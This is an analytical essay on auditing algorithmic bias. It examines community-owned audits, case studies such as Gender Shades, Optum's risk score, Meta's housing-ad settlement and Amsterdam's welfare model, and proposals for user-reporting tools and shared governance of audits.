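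Turning such a project into a bias audit would mean asking members to record their race or gender and recruiting enough people from each group. Collecting more trips from the same drivers wouldn't help much. Suppose 26 of 258 drivers belonged to a minority, and drivers' average hourly pay had a standard deviation of £4 (the figures are invented). The margin of error on the pay gap between the two groups would be about plus or minus £1.60 an hour, even if every driver had supplied thousands of trips. The audit would probably miss a gap of £1 an hour, which would matter a great deal to a driver. Minority drivers would also need to persuade other drivers to join, because the audit has to compare the two groups.

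Pooled records also carry the privacy risks that companies cite. A driver's trips can reveal a home address, and a screenshot may contain a customer's name. A community that collects these records has to store them safely and decide who may see them, with far less money for security than Uber has. It could reduce the risk by deleting names and addresses before combining the records, and by keeping only the figures the audit needs.

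The method works best where people receive individual decisions and can keep a record of them, as with pay, loan offers or insurance quotes. It works less well for hiring, because a rejected applicant may have only a short email. Applicants in Europe can ask the employer for their data, and the reply might include a score. But they would still need data from the people who got the job, who have little reason to take part.

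## Which findings lead to a fix

The Shipt workers could show that a new formula paid many of them less, but only the company could change the formula. Most audits have this problem because the owner of an audit seldom controls the system. New York's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish their audit results but not to act on them. Diakopoulos points out that audits don't guarantee accountability, because other people have to understand and use the information they produce.

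Publicity may embarrass a company into acting on an audit, or the company may choose to work with the auditor. A court can order a remedy, and a public body can change its own system. Each of these routes to a fix has one well-documented case.

| Case | Finding | Who could compel a change | What changed | Who checked afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity: face-analysis software, 2018 | Most errors on darker-skinned women | Nobody | Three named companies released more accurate versions | One of the original auditors, with a colleague |
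| Cooperation: health-risk software, 2019 | Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score | Nobody at first; New York regulators then stepped in | The developer tested a less biased version | Nobody, as far as the study reports |
| Legal compulsion: Meta's housing ads, 2022 | The government alleged that delivery depended partly on race and sex | A federal court | Meta built a system to even out delivery | A reviewer paid by Meta, then academics |
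| Public body: Amsterdam's welfare model, 2023 | The model wrongly flagged some groups more often | The city government | The city ended the pilot | Journalists, using the city's data |

### Publicity and the Gender Shades audit

In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well software from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese maker of Face++, labelled photographed faces as male or female. Their audit, Gender Shades, used portraits of parliamentarians, with roughly equal numbers of women and men and of darker-skinned and lighter-skinned people. All three products made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women.

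The auditors needed only the access any paying developer had. In December 2017 they sent the companies a draft that named none of them, and in February 2018 they published the results with the companies' names. IBM took 66 days to release a new version, and Microsoft and Megvii took about 190 days each.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the Gender Shades test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, two companies Gender Shades hadn't named. The table shows the gap in error rates between the groups each product served best and worst.

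| Company | Named in 2018? | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 points |

The named companies did much better than the others in 2018, but this doesn't show that naming caused the improvement. The researchers would need to know how much Amazon and Kairos improved over the same period, and the cells that would show this are blank. If Amazon's gap had been 49 points in May 2017, it would have narrowed as much as IBM's without Amazon being named. The researchers also didn't choose the companies at random. They added Amazon because police were using its software, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit.

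Other evidence suggests that the audit had an effect. IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their new versions, and the largest improvements were for darker-skinned women, the group the audit had singled out. Kairos knew about the audit and took it seriously, but its software still misclassified 22.5% of darker-skinned women. Perhaps companies respond more to being named in an audit than to knowing about a problem, or perhaps Kairos, as a small company, needed more time. Publicity probably sped up the fixes, but a sample of five companies is too small to tell by how much.

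The follow-up also exposed a misleading figure that would otherwise have been the only one customers had. IBM had reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while the outside test found 16.97%. IBM had counted only the faces on which its software was at least 99% confident, which left out many of the hard ones.

The improvement seems to have lasted. *Making Algorithms Public* (Geiger, Tandon and colleagues, 2024) reports that a 2020 re-audit found no significant differences by gender or skin tone in the products tested two years earlier. But the improvement was at one task, labelling faces by gender. In 2019, NIST found large racial disparities in a different task, matching a face to a particular person.

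Some critics didn't want the software fixed. They argued that police use face recognition disproportionately in minority neighbourhoods, so a more accurate product could make surveillance there more effective. In June 2020 IBM left the market, and Microsoft and Amazon stopped selling the technology to the police, at least for a time. These decisions met more of the critics' demands than the new versions had. But they came after weeks of protests about racial justice, so it's hard to know how much the audit contributed.

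### Cooperation over the health-risk software

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues audited software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. A customer of the developer gave them access to the software's scores, inputs and objective, as well as the patients' later medical records. They didn't contact the developer until they had finished, and no confidentiality agreement limited what they could publish.

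Patients whose scores were in the top 3% automatically qualified for the programme. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. The gap arose because the software predicted the cost of care, and care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of illnesses.

The study's best-known result, which is easy to misread, comes from a simulation in which the share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. It used illnesses from the year the software was trying to predict, which no real product could know in advance.

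The researchers also trained new software to predict chronic illness rather than cost. Black patients made up 26.7% of its highest-risk group, compared with 14.1% for software trained the same way to predict cost. Predicting illness nearly doubled their share, but Ragnedda and Ruiu overstate the effect when they say a closer measure of need accounts for the whole rise to 46.5%.

Doctors made the final decisions about enrolment but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. The figure would have been 18.3% if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if they had picked the patients in each band of scores whom the new software predicted to be sickest.

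The developer was Optum, according to a news report copied in the AI Incident Database. Optum repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the problem, finding that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Optum and the researchers then tried an objective that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

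The test was run on records and didn't change anyone's care. Obermeyer and colleagues, who worked with the company unpaid, described putting the improvement into a future version as a goal. Optum thanked them but called their conclusion "misleading". A news report reposted by the blog Awesome Capital (2019) said that Optum hadn't commented on whether it would adopt the changes. The 84% figure therefore shows that the developer could reduce the bias, but not that it did so for patients.

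Two New York regulators also put pressure on Optum's parent company, UnitedHealth. In a letter quoted in Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*, they cited the study and told UnitedHealth either to show that the software didn't discriminate or to stop using it. If Optum did later change the product, it would be hard to tell whether cooperation or the regulators' threat was responsible.

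Cooperating with the developer gave the researchers national data that publicity alone would not have. The data let them confirm that the problem extended beyond one hospital and test a remedy on millions of records. They also kept their independence by finishing the audit before the cooperation began. Many auditors can't do the same because they need a company's permission to start.

### Meta's settlement over housing ads

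An advertiser on Facebook can aim a housing ad at everyone in a city and still reach mostly one group, because Meta's software selects which of them see it. Journalists, academics and civil rights auditors had documented such skews for years before the United States sued Meta over them and settled the case in June 2022. Reuters (2022) reported that Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $115,054, the largest penalty the law allowed.

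That sum was trivial for Meta. The more important terms, summarised on the Justice Department's page about the case, required Meta to stop using one targeting tool for housing ads and to build a "Variance Reduction System" to even out how those ads were delivered. Outsiders had found that the tool was still biased after Meta settled an earlier case in 2019.

The new system compares two sets of percentages. The "eligible" share is a group's share of all the ads that Meta recently showed to people who fit the advertiser's criteria. The "delivered" share is the group's share of impressions for the ad in question, where each showing counts as one impression. The variance is

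½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible share − delivered share|.

If men and women each have an eligible share of 50%, and 40% of an ad's impressions go to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%. To match the eligible shares, Meta would have to move a tenth of all impressions from women to men. The system does this by raising or lowering the advertiser's bids in the auctions that decide which ad a user sees. Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

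Meta and the government agreed on targets. For example, among housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, the variance had to be no more than 10% for 91.7% of ads by gender and 81% by estimated race. Guidehouse, a consultancy that Meta proposed and pays with the government's consent, checks compliance. It recalculates the results from totals that Meta supplies, but it runs no test ads and can't examine Meta's internal data, so it can catch arithmetic mistakes more easily than errors in the totals themselves.

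### What the agreed metric left out

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) identifies three ways Meta could meet its targets without giving more people a chance to see a housing ad.

The metric counts impressions and ignores how many people saw the ad. If men and women made up equal shares of the eligible audience, an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have a variance of zero. The repeat impressions would not help other women looking for a flat.

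The targets also count every ad equally, so a campaign with a million impressions counts the same as one with a thousand. Meta is allowed to miss the 10% limit on race for 19% of ads, and it could choose the largest ones. Imana and colleagues estimated the effect using data on about 33,000 political ads, where the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all impressions. Housing ads may follow a different pattern, and there is no evidence that Meta exploits this, but the reviewer isn't required to check whether it does.

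Finally, Meta can reduce the variance by "levelling down", which means showing the ad to fewer people in the favoured group without showing it to more people in the other. Suppose an ad reaches 600 women and 400 men once each. If Meta cuts the number of women to 400, the variance falls from 10% to zero, but no more men see the ad.

To test the system in practice, Imana and colleagues ran 36 pairs of ads, each with a budget of $20 for one day. They labelled one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which turned the system on, and left the other unlabelled. The ads were actually for things like hair products, golf and universities, because Meta forbids unlabelled housing ads.

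The system did what the settlement required. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. But the ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost per person reached rose by 12%. These are largely the same effect, since a fixed budget reaches fewer people when each one costs more to reach. In four of six comparisons using the hair-product ad, both groups saw less of it.

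The measurements of variance are weaker than they look. The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them by averaging the results of the ads that had the system turned on. This method assumes the system works, and it makes those ads look close to the target. The paired ads also went to separate audiences, which may have faced different competition from other advertisers. The losses in reach are better evidence because they don't depend on the estimated shares.

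Meta has voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, for which the settlement sets no targets. When the researchers labelled the hair-product ad as housing, about 43–44% of the people who saw it were Black. With a job or credit label the figure was 55–60%, close to the 60–65% with no label. This is the best evidence in the four cases that legal obligation matters, because the company and the system were the same and only the obligation differed. However, the test used one ad and three audiences, and should be repeated.

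The loss of reach may have been avoidable. Imana and colleagues tested an alternative that splits an ad's budget, and found that it reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost. The settlement does not require Meta to adopt this alternative. In January 2023 the Justice Department said that court oversight would run until 27 June 2026. After that date, Meta's incentives for housing ads may resemble those for its job and credit ads.

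### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam had the power to fix its own system, Smart Check, which it began designing in 2019 to decide which welfare applications its investigators should examine for errors or fraud. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, reconstructs what happened. A mistaken investigation can delay payments to people who badly need them, and more than half of the city's investigations of applications found no wrongdoing.

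The model used 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and was trained on 3,400 past investigations. The city left out nationality, gender and age. It defined fairness as innocent applicants from different groups facing the same risk of being investigated.

In autumn 2021 officials presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee that included welfare recipients and their advocates. The council persuaded the city to use fewer variables and drop age. But in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, arguing that it affected fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city's data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte had approved the project, and the city continued the experiment.

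In the first bias test, in May 2022, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants of non-Western nationality as those of Western nationality, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing such software. They had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

The developers tried to correct the model by reweighting its training data. Among past applicants with serious errors in their applications, they gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. In the next test, the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that the model might still be unfair to a smaller group, such as migrant women.

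The city then tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, the pilot ran from April to July 2023 and an employee checked the model's decisions. The model flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed attention. It was also biased again, this time against women and Dutch nationals.

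The reversal could mean that the correction suited the old cases but not the new applicants. Chance may also explain it, because the wrongly flagged people among the 1,600 applications formed fairly small groups when divided by nationality and sex. The project manager wanted about another year of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said that a biased algorithm would have been very hard to justify. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte.

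After a public records request, the city released several versions of the model and data on real applicants, which allowed outsiders to check its account. The journalists confirmed the biases the city had found and discovered one it hadn't tested for, against applicants with children.

The Participation Council had feared a discriminatory system, and the pilot produced one. The council had little power. It could change the list of variables, but the experiment continued for 20 months after the council asked the city to stop. The result doesn't show that the council was better at detecting bias than the professionals who approved the project, since it objected on principle and would probably have done so even if the pilot had gone well.

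Stopping the model didn't fix the original problem either, because applications went back to the caseworkers, whose own bias the city had measured. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 had postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the council, agreed that the old process discriminated and said the council had always said so. The audit that led the city to stop the model hadn't yet led it to correct that process.

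### Audits that settled nothing

In all four cases, the people who ran the system accepted the basic measurements or agreed to a metric. Audits have much less effect when the two sides disagree about what to measure. Geiger and colleagues examine four audits that failed to end a dispute, including Gender Shades and the pymetrics audit that the company's own staff co-wrote.

The clearest example is COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. In 2016, ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The developer replied that this was the wrong measure, because defendants with the same score were about equally likely to be arrested again whatever their race. Both findings can be true of the same tool.

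| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Later arrested | 500 | 250 |
| Labelled high risk | 600 | 300 |
| Later arrested, among those labelled high risk | 400 of 600 (67%) | 200 of 300 (67%) |
| Labelled high risk, among those never arrested | 200 of 500 (40%) | 100 of 750 (13%) |

A high-risk label means the same thing in both groups, as the developer wanted. But people in group A who are not later arrested are three times as likely to receive one. When arrest rates differ, an imperfect tool can't equalise both the meaning of the label and the rates of the two kinds of error, and another audit can't settle which a court should prefer. That choice depends partly on whether arrests reflect crime or how closely the police watch each group. Legal challenges to COMPAS failed because courts treated its scores as recommendations, not decisions.

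Another dispute continued because evidence was missing. ShotSpotter, which sells police a network of microphones that listens for gunshots, offered the American Civil Liberties Union a confidential look at its code but no data, and the organisation declined. In 2021 the MacArthur Justice Center used 21 months of police records instead, and found that 86% of responses to the system's alerts ended with no report of a crime. A gun could still have been fired even if officers reported nothing, according to a study paid for by ShotSpotter. That is possible, but the company held the data that might have helped settle the question.

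The pymetrics audit led to changes at the academic conference that published it, but not in hiring software. The conference introduced conflict-of-interest disclosures and a disclaimer that it doesn't endorse the products its papers evaluate.

Geiger and colleagues conclude that auditors should focus less on settling "matters of fact" and more on opening "matters of concern", which include whether an institution should use the system at all. This fits COMPAS well, since many people first learned from the audit that courts used such scores. But if starting a debate counts as success, an audit can be called successful even when every defendant continues to receive the same score. An auditor who wants a fix still needs to establish some facts that the other side can't easily dismiss.

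### Publicity, legal power and follow-up checks

These four cases show that companies sometimes fix a system when nobody can force them to. They can't show how often each route works, because they are cases that researchers and journalists found worth studying. Gender Shades also had unusually favourable conditions, since nobody disputed that calling a woman a man was an error, and correcting it gave the companies a better product to sell. Twitter gave up automatic cropping for most photos on phones after public complaints, and apparently lost little by doing so. Publicity may do less when a fair system costs more to run or when customers want the thing that causes the bias, such as a prediction of costs.

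The difference between Meta's housing ads and its other ads suggests that legal power makes a fix more reliable. But Meta had to meet only the targets in the settlement, so the choice of metric mattered almost as much as the power to enforce it. People looking for housing would have had good reason to ask for a count of the people the ads reached.

Every follow-up check changed what was known, but only Amsterdam's led directly to another decision, because the official who received the results could stop the system. Buolamwini and Raji showed that IBM still had a problem but couldn't make IBM fix it, and Imana and colleagues were in the same position with Meta. A follow-up check is therefore more useful if a regulator or court has to consider its results before oversight ends.

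None of the four was a community-owned audit, so they provide no direct evidence of whether such audits lead to fixes. Amsterdam's Participation Council came closest to giving affected people a formal role, but it could only advise.

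## Who speaks for a community and who pays for its audits

If Amsterdam's Participation Council had been able to stop Smart Check, its 15 members would have decided for every welfare applicant in the city, including any who would have preferred the algorithm to a biased caseworker. A community that owns an audit has the same problem, because someone has to speak for all its members. Someone also has to do the work and pay for it, and a company may welcome that work as long as it changes nothing.

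Supporters of community ownership have proposed answers to each of these problems. Most are still ideas, but a few research teams have started to build tools based on them.

### Who counts as the community

Queer people, tenants and welfare applicants have no membership list, so whoever organises an audit has to decide who belongs. The people who come forward are rarely typical. In *Power to the People?*, Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) point out that invitations to take part usually miss the worst-off, such as people who read poorly, have no spare time or don't belong to the right networks. They add that the word "community" can hide differences in power.

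Choosing panel members at random would help, but a small panel can still leave out some groups. If one in ten members of a community is disabled, a random panel of 12 has a 28% chance (0.9¹²) of including no disabled people. A panel of volunteers could easily be less representative.

Members of a community also disagree with one another. In *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, Cha (2026) argues that the same chatbot answer can harm one person but not another of the same race or gender. An audit that records a single view as the group's view may leave the decision to the group's most powerful members. Psychologists have documented people in oppressed groups mistreating others in the same group.

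Cha proposes keeping the disagreement on record. Users could read how others had described a harm, then adopt, change or reject the description, and no version would become official. This would suit the chatbots Cha writes about, which adapt to each user, better than a hiring tool, because an employer needs one set of rules for everybody.

Another answer is to let anyone join and share in the decisions. Masakhane, an online network that builds translation systems for African languages, has had more than 400 participants from over 20 countries. According to Birhane and colleagues, it set no entry requirements, assigned no fixed roles, and put its public meeting agendas to a vote. One project produced 46 benchmarks (standard tests of translation quality), including some for translation from English into 39 African languages. A loosely organised community can therefore do careful technical work.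 But Masakhane's members joined because they wanted roughly the same thing, while people in a community deciding whether to reject a system may want different things.

How representative people need to be depends on the power they hold. Someone who reports that a system outed them needs no mandate, because others can check whether it happened. The people who write a rubric need a wider range of experience, because they decide how much everyone else's reports count. A veto needs the strongest mandate, because it takes the system away from community members who may want it. Birhane and colleagues likewise argue that participatory exercises run by private bodies can't replace democratic politics. A group of queer volunteers could reasonably own a bounty, but would have a weak claim to ban a product on behalf of all queer people. Imperfect representation is a poor reason to leave the rubric with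 company staff and hired auditors, because they have no mandate from the community.

### Reliving harm, often without pay

Reporting a harm can mean reliving it or revealing something private. Participants in the queer workshop that Dennler and colleagues describe pointed out further risks. Hostile outsiders could flood a bounty with disturbing material. One team suggested that young people might need their parents' consent to take part, but asking for it could reveal a teenager's sexuality.

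The same team suggested anonymous reports and a "digital toolkit" that would explain the risks and show people how to share less personal information. These measures would help, but anonymity makes it harder to check a report or detect many reports from the same person.

Testers may be able to identify harms without drawing on their own worst experiences. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), community members with no auditing expertise identified concrete harms using a list of harm types and guided questions. They considered hypothetical scenarios, which may be less distressing than searching a live system for abuse. But no company is accountable for a hypothetical system, and the paper recommends trying the method on deployed systems.

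Cha argues that the work is also unevenly shared, because people whose views differ from a chatbot's default assumptions will get more answers that need correcting. They may also have to disclose more about themselves to explain what is wrong. Letting them endorse a description that someone else has written would save them some of this effort.

A more direct reply is to pay people. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) note in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* that people already improve AI systems without pay, for example when they label pictures to prove they are human. They want companies to treat such participation as work by asking for consent, offering an alternative and compensating those who agree. But payment can attract people with no connection to the harm. Some of the paid crowd workers who ranked cases of AI bias, for instance, accepted disparities that matched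 their own stereotypes.

### Money and the aims that come with it

Dennler and colleagues expect community organisers will often have to raise their own funds. Governments and non-governmental organisations may give grants, but applicants often need the right contacts. These funders also have their own goals, which can narrow an audit's scope, as happened in Barcelona.

Foundation money tends to run out. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) observe in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that many outside auditing projects cease to exist. UberCheats, a browser extension for checking Uber drivers' pay, has disappeared. Another project, Driver's Seat, became a pay-tracking tool called FairFare, but it is unclear whether anyone used the data collected under the old name. A community should therefore decide in advance who will keep or delete its members' records if the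 funding ends.

Companies are the most awkward source of funding, because the funder may own the system being tested. A community can accept company money and still control the rubric and publication, but it will struggle to plan a second audit if the company dislikes the first.

Dennler and colleagues propose treating bounties as mutual aid, in which people help one another because they all benefit directly. Volunteers would then need less outside money and have no funder to please. Dennler and colleagues also argue that conventional audits often take years to produce results, while a community's own audit could help its members sooner. Nobody at the workshop tested this, and it seems optimistic. Members benefit from knowing about a harm, but most of the benefit comes when the company fixes it, which volunteers can't ensure. Mutual aid also replaces some of the missing money with more unpaid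 work by the people who already bear the harm. It might sustain a small weekend bounty, but a statistical audit needs secure storage, specialists and perhaps a lawyer.

### Participation without power

Sloane and colleagues use the term "participation-washing" for involving people in ways that make a project look fair without giving them influence. They describe some cities that began requiring public workshops before approving building projects. The workshops could be just for show, with experts listening and then ignoring what they heard.

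Using participation to claim legitimacy is much older than AI. Birhane and colleagues trace one form of it to British colonial rule in Africa in the 1920s, when officials governed through local chiefs and used the chiefs' involvement to justify their rule. They also quote Sherry Arnstein, who devised the ladder of participation, as saying that taking part without gaining power is "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless". Six of the seven researchers worked at Google or DeepMind, and Birhane was an intern at DeepMind at the time, so some of this criticism comes from inside the industry.

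Sloane and colleagues also give an economic reason for expecting weak participation. Technology companies profit by selling the same product in many places at little extra cost, while a real partnership with a community takes time and money in each place. A company might consult people in one city before launch, then sell the product in 50 others without asking anyone there.

Even a community-run project can end up serving a company. Masakhane's datasets and tools could help large firms build commercial products that bring little benefit to the people who speak the languages. The Māori community in New Zealand avoided this by keeping its recordings from outside companies and insisting that Māori build any resulting technology and benefit from it first. Speakers of te reo Māori had recorded and labelled 300 hours of speech in ten days in 2018, enough to build tools such as speech recognition.

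If a community that owns an audit publishes its test questions, others can check the findings, but the company can also train its system on those questions. The community could publish some of the questions and keep the rest for a later test.

Defenders reply that token participation should be fixed by giving communities more power, including the power to refuse. That is reasonable, but limited participation can still bring about changes. Amsterdam's council, for example, persuaded the city to drop age from its model. Before joining an audit, a community group could ask whether it may publish results that the organiser dislikes. If not, the group may still get a small improvement, but it should think carefully before lending its name to the audit.

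### Auditing tools designed with teachers in Hawai'i

Hawai'i requires its public schools to teach Hawaiian culture and language, and many of its teachers now prepare lessons with AI. For *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) ran four one-hour workshops with 22 teachers at two elementary schools on O'ahu in March 2025. Each teacher received a $40 gift card.

The researchers showed the teachers a maths puzzle about picking pineapples, a chatbot playing Captain James Cook, and AI-generated pictures of a Hawaiian classroom and a traditional bamboo stamp. The teachers discussed these examples and then sketched tools that would help them find problems. They came up with three main ideas:

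- a tool that traces an answer's sources, including who taught the author;
- a display of the perspectives that an answer includes and leaves out;
- a way to flag doubtful answers, which pupils could also use to practise critical reading.

The first idea differs from ordinary fact-checking because Hawaiian stories and proverbs have several legitimate interpretations, and the teachers wanted to know whose they were reading. An outside auditor who checked only whether a citation was accurate would not have told them that.

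The workshops also showed how much members of one community can differ. Most teachers found the pineapple puzzle offensive because of the part plantations played in the colonisation of Hawai'i, but some didn't think it was biased. Teachers in one workshop had never heard of the bamboo stamp, so they couldn't have recognised a bad picture of it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that newcomers start with simpler tasks while people with more cultural knowledge review difficult cases.

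Somebody would have to decide who has that knowledge, and the teachers disagreed about who should be in charge. Teachers in one workshop favoured state education officials, those in another wanted no government or political involvement, and those in a third preferred to let each school decide.

The researchers combined the ideas into a design for a browser extension with a shared database of reports. The community would host the database locally and share it only with people it trusts, so it would control the scope, rubric, data and testing. The teachers had less power in the workshops. The researchers chose the examples, analysed the discussions and published the results. Two of the nine team members were Native Hawaiian, but the three who analysed the transcripts were all cultural outsiders. Google was among the funders, although the examples of flawed output came from both its own Gemini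 and ChatGPT.

The design let teachers act on a finding the same day, an advantage that most community audits lack. The teachers mainly wanted to decide whether a lesson plan was suitable, or whether to use AI at all, and showed little interest in getting AI companies to change their products. This works because teachers can choose not to use a chatbot, whereas a prisoner whose parole depends partly on a risk score can't opt out of it.

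### MonitrLLM

The Hawaiian tool is only a design, but a team at Brown University and the University of Pennsylvania has built a working system for collecting users' reports. Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026), in *MonitrLLM*, tested it for two weeks with 26 students who used ChatGPT. After a conversation, a student could open a browser extension and fill in a short form:

1. The student described the conversation and what it was for.
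2. The student explained how it went and rated it from 1 to 5.
3. The student pasted in ChatGPT's link for sharing the conversation.
4. The system fetched the full transcript and stored it with the student's answers.

The researchers could analyse 194 of the students' 206 reports. The average rating was 4.19 out of 5, but in 45 conversations (23%) the student's notes or rating indicated that the goal had not been met. Conversations with follow-up questions failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for single exchanges. One student gave a rating of 4 after 16 follow-ups while noting that about a tenth of the information was wrong, a conversation the company would have seen as a long chat with a satisfied user.

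These figures measure whether ChatGPT was useful, not whether it was biased. A bias audit would need to record which groups the users belonged to and collect many more reports. If 40 of the 194 reports had come from a minority group, the margin of error on the gap in failure rates would have been about plus or minus 15 percentage points. The true margin would be wider, because some students submitted several reports. The students also chose which conversations to report, so the 23% doesn't apply to everything they asked.

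In the pilot, the students controlled only what they submitted, which they could later delete. The researchers wrote the form, ran the system that stored the data, defined the types of failure and published the results. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that a community should help decide what to measure. The students were paid only through a raffle for six $50 gift cards, so at least 20 of them received nothing.

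A community could take over most of these powers by running its own copy of the software, which is free and comes with an adjustable form and instructions for hosting the data. Two foundations, MacArthur and Heising-Simons, helped pay for the work, but a community would have to cover its own running costs. It would also depend on OpenAI to keep offering shareable links.

### Aggregated individual reporting

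Dai and colleagues propose a more general system, which they first described in June 2025. People who interact with an AI system or are affected by it would report bad experiences as they occurred. An administrator would combine the reports, look for patterns and act when the evidence reached a set level. The administrator could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside organisation.

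The American system for reporting vaccine side effects works similarly. One report of heart inflammation after a COVID-19 vaccination proves little, but analysis of many reports helped show that the risk was concentrated in younger men. By contrast, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which must reply. Academics have found troubling patterns in those complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that resulted from such patterns.

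Reports are difficult to interpret because some people are more likely to complain than others. Suppose a bank's algorithm assesses 1,000 Black applicants and 4,000 others, and a non-profit receives 40 reports of unfair rejection from the first group and 60 from the second. That is 4% of Black applicants and 1.5% of the others, a ratio of about 2.7.

If wronged applicants in both groups were equally likely to report, unfair rejections would be 2.7 times as common among Black applicants. If wronged Black applicants were only half as likely to report, the true ratio would be about 5.3. But if they were 2.7 times as likely to report, perhaps because a local group had publicised the scheme, there would be no difference between the groups. The non-profit would also need to know how many people in each group had applied, and the bank holds that information.

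Dai and colleagues say that systems with all these features aren't in mainstream use for AI. There are partial examples. In one that Dai and colleagues have studied, doctors give feedback on software that takes notes during appointments, and the hospital collects the reports and can pass problems to the developer. Mozilla's RegretsReporter collected YouTube recommendations that volunteers wished they hadn't watched, and found that people who didn't speak English were worst affected. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed its algorithm. FairFare had more success, as its statistics on drivers' pay helped labour organisers and contributed to new legislation.

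The community's powers depend on who runs the scheme. If a developer runs it, people can report harm, but they can't see other people's reports or publish patterns in them unless the developer lets them. If a community organisation runs it, the community can hold the reports, decide what counts as a pattern and publish the result.

### Mixed designs

Splitting the powers between a community and a better-funded partner could ease several of these problems at once.

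| Design | What the community controls | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A professional auditor works with community groups | Varies, but often includes finding participants and advising on scope | Tried by Eticas |
| A government pays for tests that community groups help carry out | Part of the testing | Tried in American housing studies in the 1970s |
| Youth centres look after the data and technology companies supply the tools | Data, rubric and judging | Proposal based on the queer workshop |
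| A public fund pays and the community writes the rubric | Scope, rubric and publication | Proposal |
| A hired auditor answers to a community board | Choice of auditor, scope and publication | Proposal |
| A city writes audit rights into its software contracts | Whatever the contract grants | Proposal |

A public fund would spare communities from asking companies for money, but officials would still choose which communities to support. They could limit their influence by awarding multi-year grants and letting recipients write the rubric. One participant in the queer workshop wanted a general method for writing rubrics instead of a single rubric for everyone. A fund could pay different groups to use such a method, but it would then need a way to handle conflicting results.

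A community board would suit audits that need statistics or access to code. Its members would choose the auditor and decide which harms to examine, and the auditor would choose the methods. If they disagreed about the results, each could publish its own interpretation, as some agreements between First Nations communities and researchers allow.

However, the board would create a new conflict of interest, because an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to find the harms the board expects. Fixed fees and back-checks, as in the Gujarat pollution experiment, could help with this too.

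A customer can refuse to buy a system unless the company changes it, whereas a fund or a board has no way to force a change. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026) proposes using city contracts to enforce standards, access for auditors and limits on what a system may do. A contract could require the vendor to answer the board's findings by a set date, and commit the city to suspending the software if the vendor didn't. The board would then have some influence over the remedy, but elected officials would make the final decision. This would cover only systems that public bodies buy, so people rejected by a private employer's hiring software would still need a law that gave them similar rights.
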